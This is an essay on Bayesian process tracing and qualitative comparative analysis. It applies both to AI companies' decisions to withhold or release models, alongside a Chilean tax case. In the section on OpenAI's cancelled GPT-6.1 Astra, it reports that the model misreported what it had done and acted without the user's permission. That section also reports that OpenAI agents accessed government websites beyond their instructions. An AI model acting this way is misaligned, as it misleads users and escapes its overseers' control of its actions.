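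### Which document would decide?

The cyber explanation is the best supported of the four. People at Anthropic were worried about hacking before the decision, the company gave the model to defenders, and it later released the same model widely only with the cyber abilities blocked. The cost explanation also has support, because Anthropic said in its own draft that the model had to become more efficient before a general release. Publicity probably affected how the company presented the decision, but there is little evidence that publicity or the wish for better relations with the government caused it. The explanation that Anthropic feared copying has the least support.

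Anthropic may have withheld Mythos because of both danger and cost. If the model was expensive and processors were scarce, the sales staff had less to gain from an early launch, and the people worried about hacking would have met less resistance. Either problem alone might also have been enough to keep Mythos from the public in April.

Anthropic's internal plan for a general release, in the versions its staff used between March and June, is the document most likely to settle this. It should list the launch conditions and show when each team agreed that its condition had been met. If the infrastructure team said in early April that it could serve the public, and only the safeguards team objected, then a shortage of processors can't explain the delay. If the infrastructure team said it couldn't serve the public before June, Anthropic would have had to wait even with perfect safeguards. The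 danger of hacking would still explain why the first users were defenders, but not why everybody else waited until June.

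## How can the evidence for rival explanations be weighed in numbers?

An investigator might describe Anthropic's leaked draft about Mythos as "close to conclusive" and the dates of its capacity deals as "weak" evidence, but readers will interpret those words differently. Bayesian process tracing replaces them with numbers, using Bayes's rule, a theorem about how new evidence should change a belief. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give step-by-step instructions for applying the method to a single historical case. They treat a probability as the degree of belief that is rational given the available information, so an investigator can assign one to an event that happened only once.

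### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

Suppose we have two explanations of the same decision. The prior odds tell us how much more probable the first is than the second before we look at some new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio tells us how many times more probable that evidence is if the first explanation is true than if the second is. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after we have taken the evidence into account:

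posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, where H₁ and H₂ are the explanations, E is the evidence and the vertical bar means "given":

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The rule follows from writing the probability that H₁ and E are both true in two ways, P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) = P(E) × P(H₁ | E), and doing the same for H₂. When we divide the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels out, so we don't have to estimate how probable the evidence was overall.

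For example, suppose danger and cost seem equally likely to explain a delay, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. We then find a memo that is four times as probable if danger caused the delay as if cost did. The posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of danger, a probability of 4/5, or 80%. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of danger would reach even odds after reading the same memo.

To estimate the probabilities, Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining in turn that each explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would then be. This also applies to statements, where the evidence is that somebody said something, not that what they said is true.

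Prior odds are harder to justify. Fairfield and Charman suggest starting with equal odds, choosing odds that reflect what we already know, or trying several starting points to see whether the conclusion changes. An author can also publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds.

### The decibel scale

Likelihood ratios can range from barely above one to many thousands, so Fairfield and Charman convert them to decibels, the unit engineers use for loudness. The weight of a piece of evidence in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A positive weight favours the first explanation and a negative weight favours the second.

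| Likelihood ratio | Decibels | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 7 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 20 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 99.9% |

Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought one decibel was the smallest change in belief that people could reliably quantify. One decibel is roughly the change from even odds to odds of 5 to 4. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, which in sound is the difference between a quiet bedroom and an ordinary conversation.

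They argue that this scale suits human intuition because our senses respond to ratios more than to absolute differences. That may be true of hearing, but it doesn't show that we judge memos the same way. A more practical advantage is that decibels can be added. Two pieces of evidence worth 7 and 3 decibels are together worth 10, provided we assess the second in light of the first.

### Hoop and smoking-gun tests as ratios

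We can also express hoop tests and smoking-gun tests as likelihood ratios. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, while passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms it. Each test has one ratio for finding the evidence and another for searching properly and not finding it. The table uses made-up probabilities for the earlier imaginary example of a company that postponed a launch from March to May.

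| Evidence | Probability if danger caused the postponement | Probability if it did not | Weight if found | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the chief executive had the testers' report before the postponement | 0.98 | 0.6 | +2 dB | −13 dB |
| Smoking gun: the chief executive wrote that only the break-ins were preventing the launch | 0.1 | 0.002 | +17 dB | −0.4 dB |

If the chief executive had the report, the ratio is 0.98/0.6, or about 1.6, which hardly changes the odds on danger. If not, the ratio is 0.02/0.4, so the odds fall to a twentieth of what they were. In the smoking-gun test, finding the message multiplies the odds by 50, while not finding it leaves them almost unchanged.

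Fairfield and Charman think we can do without names for tests, such as "smoking gun", because what matters is the ratio of the evidence's probability under one explanation to its probability under the rival. They mention a published illustration of a smoking gun in which these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.05. That ratio is 4, or 6 decibels, which is noticeable but far from decisive.

The numbers can also help an investigator decide what to look for first. *Formal Bayesian process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2015), an earlier working paper, shows how to calculate the average weight of evidence that a search should yield in favour of whichever explanation is true. In the example above, at even prior odds, searching for proof that the chief executive had the report yields about 2.9 decibels on average. Searching for the smoking gun yields only 0.9, because it would be stronger evidence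 if found but probably doesn't exist.

### Why did Chile's right vote to tax the rich?

Fairfield and Charman tried the method on a case that Fairfield had already studied in the ordinary way. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax benefit for owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had long defended the benefit, but this time it voted for abolition.

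The vote came during a presidential campaign. Chile's Catholic bishops had denounced the country's inequality, and the right's candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the government for it. President Ricardo Lagos replied by challenging the right to help him abolish the benefit within 24 hours. In the published appendix, Fairfield and Charman compare four explanations:

- The president's appeal to fairness made the right afraid of losing votes if it refused.
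- Chile's stable political institutions encouraged the parties to cooperate.
- Electoral competition made the right adopt whatever policy suited the median voter financially.
- The right's wealthy supporters had less to lose than before, because they had sold many of the eligible shares.

They assume that exactly one of these is true. They then assess six pieces of evidence, drawing on Fairfield's 216 interviews and her archival research. The first is that the government had considered abolishing the benefit several times since 1990 and had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman give this a probability of 20% if the appeal was the cause, but only 0.02% if institutions were, since the same institutions had existed all along. The ratio is 1,000, so the evidence favours the appeal over institutions by 30 decibels. They give it a probability of 10% if the wealthy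 had sold their shares, so it favours the appeal over that explanation by only 3 decibels.

The second piece of evidence is that Lagos and a finance ministry official both said the exchange with Lavín had forced the right to give way. Fairfield and Charman put the probability of these statements at 60% if that was true and at 6% under each of the other explanations, because the government would have liked to tell this story even if it was false. They treat the two statements as one piece of evidence, since the president and the ministry had surely discussed the matter.

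They also repeated the analysis for a very sceptical reader, who starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 against the appeal when it is compared with each rival, or −50 decibels. In the comparison with institutions, the first two pieces of evidence raise this to −10 decibels. The third, an official's report that the government had tried and failed to negotiate abolition with business a few years earlier, adds 26 decibels. Even this reader should now favour the appeal over the institutional explanation by about 40 to 1. But the first two pieces of evidence leave the comparison with the share sales explanation at −37 decibels, so the remaining argument is about that rival. The later evidence includes a right-wing deputy's statement that the opposition had reluctantly accepted the reform "so as not to harm the presidential option".

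The numbers didn't change the conclusion. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that this could mean either that the original reasoning was sound or that the same intuitions produced both the narrative and the numbers. The exercise did show that a reader who remained unconvinced would have to believe either that the appeal was extremely improbable from the start or that the evidence was far weaker than Fairfield and Charman had judged. It also made them take the explanation about share sales more seriously, and they admit that the original account should have discussed it explicitly. But the appendix was longer than the whole original article, which also covered three other cases.

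### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the new model. Some newspapers called this a delay, but it sounds like a cancellation, because OpenAI would concentrate instead on making later and more capable models safer, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's original report.

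Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and at staying within its authorised scope. Reporter.gr says that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

The model was better in other respects. It could complete more demanding tasks without human help, wrote better, and was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain told CBS News that there is a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

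The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites, and it had paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was due to open on the Tuesday, the day after the cancellation was announced, and the heads of the leading AI companies were to meet President Trump in Washington the same day.

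There are at least two explanations. OpenAI may have cancelled the model because of its test results, or because of public and political pressure after a summer of incidents. In the second case, the test results gave OpenAI a respectable reason to give for the decision.

The timing is limited evidence. We know when OpenAI announced the decision, but not when it made it. OpenAI has presented new models at past conferences, so it may have made the announcement on the Monday because developers would otherwise have asked on the Tuesday where the new one was. As for the meeting in Washington, cancelling a model was unlikely to please Trump, who had dismissed the idea that AI could endanger humanity as a "hoax", but it might have impressed OpenAI's critics in both parties.

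Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and that a spokesperson promised more models soon. This counts against the idea that pressure kept OpenAI from releasing anything, although the pressure may have applied only to its most powerful model. A cheaper model from the same 6.1 generation would be a better test. If OpenAI released one with the same two faults, it would be hard to argue that the faults alone had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

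### A worked example

The following calculation uses invented probabilities to show how the method works. It compares the claim that the test failures were decisive, meaning that OpenAI would have released the model in October if it had passed the tests, with the claim that they were not. The prior odds are even.

The first piece of evidence is OpenAI's general statement that the model did not meet its safety standards. Suppose the probability that OpenAI would say this was 0.9 if the failures were decisive and 0.6 if they weren't, since a company with other reasons might well have said the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

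The second piece of evidence is that OpenAI admitted two specific regressions. Suppose the probability of this was 0.5 if the failures were decisive, because companies often keep such details to themselves, and 0.1 if they weren't. The ratio is 5, and multiplying the two ratios gives posterior odds of 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88% that the failures were decisive. In decibels, the statement contributes 1.8 and the admissions 7.0, for a total of 8.8.

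There is good reason to give the admissions more weight than the general statement. It was awkward for OpenAI to admit that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within its authorised scope, because its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had only just claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better at this than its predecessor. Companies also tend to publish their best results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own note that the scores it gave for GPT-6 Astra were the highest at any level of effort, and two Stanford researchers complained that the system card didn't always explain the tests properly. Details are missing here too. Neither CBS News nor Reporter.gr says how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra scored, so outsiders can't tell whether the regressions were large enough to stop a launch.

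However, both pieces of evidence came from OpenAI. A company that had decided to cite safety as its reason would want details to support it, so once we have heard the general statement, the details are less surprising even if the failures weren't decisive. If we therefore raise the second probability from 0.1 to 0.25, the ratio for the admissions falls from 5 to 2, the posterior odds fall to 3 to 1, and the posterior probability falls to 75%.

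The starting point matters as well.

| Prior probability that the failures were decisive | Treating the two items as independent | Allowing for the shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 43% |
| 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% |

Someone who distrusts OpenAI might start at 20%, though the previous month's events might lead others to start higher. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). This shows that OpenAI was willing to slow down because of test results. But it released the model within a month, so the episode is weaker evidence that it would give up a model altogether.

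Even a high posterior wouldn't show that OpenAI cared mainly about safety. The failures could have been decisive because OpenAI feared harm, customer complaints, or both.

### Evidence from the same source

Dependence between pieces of evidence is easy to overlook when there are many news reports. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) and Reporter.gr all describe the two regressions. If we gave each article a ratio of 5 and included the general statement, the odds would come to 187.5 to 1, or more than 99%. But all three rely on what Jain said. Once we have read one of them, we would expect the others to say much the same whether or not the failures were decisive, so their ratios are close to 1.

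The correct procedure is to estimate the probability of each new piece of evidence given the explanation and all the evidence we have already used. For two pieces of evidence:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The formula can also expose inconsistent estimates. In the worked example, 0.1 was the probability of the admissions if the failures weren't decisive, and 0.6 was the probability of the general statement. If 0.1 covers all cases, with or without a general statement, then the probability of the admissions given the statement can't be higher than 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. An estimate of 0.25 would therefore mean that 0.1 was too low.

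Different sources can also depend on each other. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May, and who may have learned it from the newspaper. In OpenAI's case, an engineer's account would add little if the engineer had only read the company's announcement, and much more if the engineer had seen the test results before anyone decided what to do.

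### What if both explanations are true?

The explanations so far have been mutually exclusive, but test failures and outside pressure could both have influenced OpenAI. Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing mixed motives into grades, such as "predominantly" one motive, "mostly" one, or both about equally. They admit that the exact boundaries between grades are hard to define.

A simpler approach is to ask whether each factor would have been enough by itself to stop the October release. This gives four states: neither was enough, only the test failures were, only the pressure was, or each was. Only one of these states can be true, even though the two factors can occur together. "Neither" includes cases where a third factor was responsible and cases where the failures and the pressure were enough only in combination.

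The next table is also purely illustrative. It gives each state a prior probability of 25% and uses two pieces of evidence: the admitted regressions and the timing of the cancellation, which came within days of the training pause.

| State | Probability of the admissions | Probability of the timing | Product | Posterior (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither was enough | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 5% |
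| Only the test failures | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Only the pressure | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Each was enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% |

We get the posteriors by dividing each product by the sum of all four, which is 0.42. Adding the posteriors of the relevant states gives a probability of about 83% that the test failures were enough and about 71% that the pressure was enough. These add up to more than 100% because the most probable state counts towards both. If we had allowed only the two middle rows, we would have given the test failures a 67% probability of being responsible and the pressure 33%, because evidence for one would have had to count against the other.

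Suppose we add OpenAI's promise to release more models soon as evidence, and judge that OpenAI was half as likely to make it if the pressure was enough to stop a release as if it wasn't. The probability that the pressure was enough then falls from 71% to 56%, while the figure for the test failures stays at 83%.

It stays the same because equal priors treat the two factors as unrelated. Someone who thinks two factors are rarely each strong enough on their own might give that state a prior of only 5%, with 30% for each factor alone and 35% for neither. The original two pieces of evidence would then give a 19% probability that each was enough, instead of 60%. The evidence in the table can't settle which prior is better, because it doesn't show how the two factors were related. OpenAI's launch plans could settle this. If staff were still preparing an October launch after the training pause, and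 stopped only when the test results arrived, then the pressure up to that point had not been enough.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

One objection is that nobody knows whether the probability of OpenAI's admissions was 0.1 or 0.25. Fairfield and Charman largely accept this. In their working paper, they say they revised their numbers for Chile several times before the numbers became reasonably stable and consistent, and that they might not get similar ones if they started again. They think giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, because the ends of the range are just as arbitrary.

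They also point out that we don't need the arithmetic when the evidence is overwhelming, and that small changes to the numbers can reverse the result when the evidence is mixed, which is when the arithmetic should be most useful. The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is mixed in this way. If we start from a probability of 20%, the final probability is above or below one half depending on how we treat the shared source.

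They respond by varying the numbers to see how the result changes. For Chile, they repeated the calculation after multiplying their lowest probabilities by 50, which makes the evidence much less decisive. They also think the numbers help locate a disagreement. Two people who argue about whether OpenAI was sincere may find that they agree about the general statement and disagree only about how readily a company would admit to specific faults. They could then look at how often companies have admitted such faults with nothing to gain.

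I think the best case for the method is that an analyst can show which assumption lowers the figure from 88% to 75%, which gives readers something to check. They would learn very little from "88%" alone.

### Missing explanations

The calculation can compare only the explanations we include in it. "The test failures were not decisive" covers many explanations, and the evidence may be much more probable under some of them than under others.

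Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with the question of why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons after the Second World War. The political scientist Andrew Bennett had compared the theory of a moral taboo with the claim that there was no such taboo. He gave the taboo a prior of 40%, and considered evidence that decision-makers had discussed moral constraints. He put the probability of such discussions at 0.9 with a taboo and 0.7 without, which raised the taboo's probability to 46%. Fairfield and Charman divided "no taboo" into two explanations with equal priors. They kept 0.7 for the explanation that leaders were deterred by the threat of retaliation, because such leaders might well have talked about morality to avoid looking weak. They chose 0.3 for the explanation that leaders thought the weapons useless, because those leaders had less reason to talk about morality. This raised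 the probability of a taboo to about 54%.

Overlooking a rival explanation could make OpenAI's official account look too strong. Perhaps OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because a better model was nearly ready. A company has little to lose by admitting the faults of a model it no longer wants to sell, so we might give the admissions a probability of 0.4 under this explanation, compared with 0.1 if the cause was outside pressure. Suppose we keep a prior of 50% for the test failures, give each of these two rivals 25%, and give the general statement a probability of 0.6 under both rivals. The probability that the test failures were decisive then falls from 88% to 75%, and the probability of the "better model" explanation is 20%. These figures are again invented, but overlooking one explanation can matter as much as an error in a likelihood ratio.

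No list of explanations is complete. Fairfield and Charman reply that all research compares the best explanations available. When a new one is proposed, they say, we should add it, assign new priors and start again.

### Zaks's critique

In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, the political scientist Sherry Zaks (2020) examines four claims made by the method's supporters: that it allows causal inference from research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order in which researchers consider evidence doesn't matter, that it makes them engage fully with rival explanations, and that it prevents confirmation bias and explanations invented to fit the facts. She concludes that the method offers a useful framework for such back-and-forth research but currently introduces more bias than it corrects. She also asks what else researchers could have learned in the time it takes to master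 it.

Bennett, Fairfield and Charman replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that they saw the state of the method very differently. They tried to clarify how to handle exclusive explanations, how to compare more than two of them, and how to judge what a piece of evidence implies.

Their disagreement is partly about whether to judge the mathematics or the people who use it. For example, if we assess each piece of evidence given all the earlier ones, the formula must give the same answer in any order. But a person who reads OpenAI's statement first may find later evidence easier to reconcile with it, and may choose different numbers from someone who began with the training pause. Fairfield and Charman say that if two orders give different answers, we have made a mistake, and they repeated the Chilean analysis in a different order as a check. This can catch inconsistent numbers, but not a bias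 that affects the analyst's judgement in both orders.

Zaks (2022) responded in *Return to the Scene of the Crime* by working through a simple example to test whether the literature equips a reasonable scholar to rigorously analyze even the most straightforward case. This is a fair way to judge a method meant to give clear instructions.

An even more direct test would be to give several analysts the same evidence and have them estimate the likelihood ratios separately. In their working paper, Fairfield and Charman said they were studying how much conclusions change when scholars reason with numbers instead of without them. But analysts could reach the same verdict both ways and still disagree with one another about the ratios. How closely they would agree remains an open question. For GPT-6.1 Astra, suppose some analysts gave the admissions a ratio of 2 and others gave them 10. Starting from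 even prior odds, they would all conclude that the test failures were probably decisive, but their estimates of that probability would range from 75% to 94%.

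## Which combinations of conditions go with withholding?

Investigators usually apply process tracing and Bayesian weighing to one decision at a time. If we compare several decisions, we can also check whether the supposed cause of one delay was present when companies released other models on time.

A condition may matter only in combination with others, so counting how often companies withheld models with and without each condition could miss its effect. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality. Everyone lost access because of the order and the lack of a reliable check together. Nobody had lost access for lack of a check before the order, and the order would not have affected Americans if Anthropic had had a working check.

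Different combinations can also lead to the same outcome. OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly because it feared misuse, and held back its text watermark at least partly, it seems, because it feared losing users. The causes of release also need not be the opposites of the causes of withholding. A dangerous test result may be enough to stop a launch, but a clean one isn't enough to cause a launch, because the company may still lack processors or customers.

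### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when the condition is present. A company has to train a model before selling it, so training is necessary for a sale but not sufficient. A court order closing all of a company's servers would be sufficient for withholding its hosted models but not necessary, since companies withhold models without one.

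Many causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called one common type an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Anthropic's lack of a nationality check was an INUS condition.

Some necessary conditions are too common to explain anything. Ragin points out in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) that almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, but so did nearly everybody else. Similarly, every laboratory that has withheld a model employed engineers, but so did the laboratories that released theirs.

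### How qualitative comparative analysis works

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to find combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, Rubinson and Ragin (2025) consider it best suited to 10 to 50 cases, which is often too many for a researcher to compare from memory and too few for most statistical methods.

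The researcher starts with the outcome, such as withholding, and chooses cases in which it could have happened. A model that a company never finished training would be a poor case, because there was nothing to release. The researcher then chooses conditions that might matter and writes a rule for each, so that someone else could code the cases the same way. In the simplest version, each condition is coded as present (1) or absent (0).

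The researcher then builds a truth table with one row for every possible combination of conditions, so k conditions give 2ᵏ rows. Cases with the same combination go into the same row. If some cases in a row have the outcome and others don't, the row is contradictory, and the researcher goes back to the cases to look for a coding mistake or a missing condition.

Two numbers describe how well a condition, or a combination of conditions, fits the outcome. If Xᵢ is case i's score on the condition and Yᵢ is its score on the outcome, then:

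consistency = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Xᵢ

coverage = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Yᵢ

Here "min" means the smaller of the two scores, and Σ means the sum over all cases. When every score is 0 or 1, consistency is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome, and coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. If 20 models had a dangerous test result and companies withheld 17 of them, consistency would be 17/20, or 0.85. If companies withheld 34 models altogether, coverage would be 17/34, or 0.5.

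For cases such as companies or countries, Rubinson and Ragin treat a consistency below 0.80 as a sign that the combination doesn't reliably go with the outcome. To test whether a condition is necessary, we calculate the share of cases with the outcome that also had the condition, which is the same calculation as coverage. Rubinson and Ragin require this share to be at least 0.9.

They demonstrate the method on interviews with 39 women whom the United States had sent back to Mexico after they crossed the border without authorisation. The outcome was whether a woman intended to cross again. One combination linked to that intention was little education, no job, strong ties to the United States and long experience of crossing. Its consistency was 0.99, meaning that women who fit the description almost always intended to cross again. Its coverage was only 0.27, because most of the women who intended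 to cross again did not fit the description.

Rubinson and Ragin also state that QCA is a descriptive technique and can't establish causation by itself. A researcher who finds that two conditions go with withholding still has to study individual decisions to find out why.

### What data exist?

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no QCA of AI release decisions, though one may exist elsewhere. Researchers have applied the method to related subjects. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021) uses 19 cases to examine why people do or don't adopt an encryption program, and *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) examines why students plan to hide their use of AI. Both concern people who use software, whose choices differ from those of the companies that decide whether to release it.

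Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) has the closest existing data. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, and he included two weaker ones for other reasons.

In all nine cases, the developers published details of the model's design and training. They were less willing to publish the training code, the data or the weights. Five of the nine kept the training code private, and only one, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, came with its full training data. Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model whose weights outsiders could obtain before Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed its paper on GPT-3 by four months and DeepMind its paper on Gopher by nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. A QCA would have to choose one of these outcomes,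 because a developer could publish the method, withhold the weights and delay the paper for the same model.

Cottier also recorded the developers' reasons. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI based decisions partly on concern about misuse, and protecting commercial secrets seemed to be another motive for keeping models closed. Meta, EleutherAI and the BigScience project published models partly in reaction to this secrecy, arguing that researchers needed access. AI21 let customers query its Jurassic-1-Jumbo model but did not release the weights, and said it wanted to make AI more widely accessible. Cottier thought commercial interest could explain most of that.

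Cottier's sources were public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. His account of Google's reasons relies on one former engineer. He warns that he often generalised from a few cases in a narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

The conditions in a truth table should be facts that could be true whether or not the company withheld the model, such as whether a test had revealed a danger or whether a rival already offered something similar. These rationales can't be used as they stand. "The company withheld the model because of misuse" is already a claim about the cause, so coding it as a condition would assume the answer.

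Even these facts can be hard to establish. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but didn't publish the paper on it until a year later, so somebody who listed GPT-3's rivals in early 2021 would have missed it. But if OpenAI hadn't heard about Gopher either, the incomplete list might be better for explaining OpenAI's decisions.

### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He then postponed it twice. According to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*, he attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time.

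OpenAI delayed the launch a second time on 12 July, the week before it was due. Altman wrote, "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," in a post reproduced in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, and gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as saying that this model "can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not withdraw it once people had downloaded it.

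OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry. Phillips pointed out in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that Chinese companies were leading the movement to publish open models. But OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime.

In August OpenAI released the model in two sizes. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that its researchers had imitated an attacker by training copies of the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these copies did not reach the "High" level in the company's safety framework. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the copies.

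Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report the same experiments and add that the altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High". They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They worked at OpenAI, and "contributed" allows for other reasons, but the statement supports the view that the tests affected the August decision.

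We learn less from it about July. Altman said OpenAI needed time for more tests, and neither he nor Clark said a test had already found something dangerous. Perhaps one had, or perhaps the tests were behind schedule.

### Ten decisions in a truth table

The following illustrative table contains ten decisions discussed in this and earlier sections. A real study would need more cases and more careful coding.

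Condition D is present if someone at the developer had reported a serious danger or failure in the version on offer, and the developer hadn't since judged it resolved. R is present if a comparable rival model was already available. P is present if the developer had another product ready to sell. A capital letter means the condition is present, and a small letter means it is absent.

| Decision | Danger reported | Rival available | Other product | Outcome |
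|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version, February 2019 | Yes | No | No | Withheld |
| GPT-2, largest version, November 2019 | No | Yes | No | Released |
| First Claude, 2022 | No | No | No | Withheld |
| First Claude, March 2023 | No | Yes | No | Released |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withheld for ten days |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
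| OpenAI's open-weight model, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Released |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Withheld |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withheld |

Three conditions give 2³ = 8 possible rows, and the ten decisions fill seven of them.

| Row | Cases | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| D R P | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-6.1 Astra | 2 of 2 |
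| D R p | None | Unknown |
| D r P | Mythos Preview | 1 of 1 |
| D r p | GPT-2 in February | 1 of 1 |
| d R P | Open-weight model in July and in August | 1 of 2 |
| d R p | GPT-2 in November, Claude in 2023 | 0 of 2 |
| d r P | Fable 5 | 0 of 1 |
| d r p | Claude in 2022 | 1 of 1 |

The developers withheld the model in all four cases with a reported danger, so the condition's consistency is 4/4 = 1.00. They withheld models in six cases altogether, so its coverage is 4/6 = 0.67. That is well below 0.9, so a reported danger was not necessary for withholding.

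The absence of a reported danger was not enough for release either. No danger had been reported in any of the four releases, but the same was true when Anthropic withheld the first Claude in 2022 and when OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025.

The perfect consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the condition depends on what companies report. A company that delays a model has a reason to mention an alarming test result, while a company that releases one on time may never mention a similar result. So some releases coded "No" may belong under "Yes".

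### Recoding one case

The coding of the July delay is the most disputed in the table. If we assume that a company wouldn't postpone a launch at a week's notice to "review high-risk areas" unless it had seen something worrying, we would change the July delay's first condition to "Yes". The consistency of a reported danger would remain perfect (5/5), and its coverage would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 (5/6). The contradictory row would also disappear, because the July decision would move to the same row as GPT-6.1 Astra, leaving only the August release in its original row.

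The change makes the table much tidier, but that doesn't justify it, because we have learned nothing new about OpenAI. Rubinson and Ragin advise researchers to go back to the cases when they find a contradiction, which is sensible if they find new evidence there. A log showing that a test had failed before 12 July would justify the change.

The coding of Fable 5 is also open to dispute. We coded the danger as resolved because Anthropic had blocked the model's cybersecurity abilities. If we coded the underlying model, Fable 5 would have the same three conditions as Mythos Preview but the opposite outcome, and the consistency of a reported danger would fall from 4/4 to 4/5, or 0.80. We could resolve this contradiction by adding a fourth condition, whether the safeguards were ready, but Anthropic is the only source for that.

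Researchers can reduce such problems by letting the companies object. For the 2023 transparency index, Bommasani and colleagues notified ten developers of their scores before publication and allowed them to contest any of them. All ten replied, and eight disputed at least one score. Researchers coding release decisions could do the same. They could also ask a second person to code the conditions without knowing which models the companies had withheld, though this would be difficult with cases as famous as GPT-2.

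The choice of cases matters too. All ten decisions attracted attention, and most companies' ordinary launches are missing. Most of those launches would probably belong in the row d R P, with no reported danger, a comparable rival and other products on sale. If we added 18 of them, the July delay would be one of 20 cases in its row instead of one of two.

### Simplifying the table

The next step is Boolean minimisation. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference given the others, and we can drop it.

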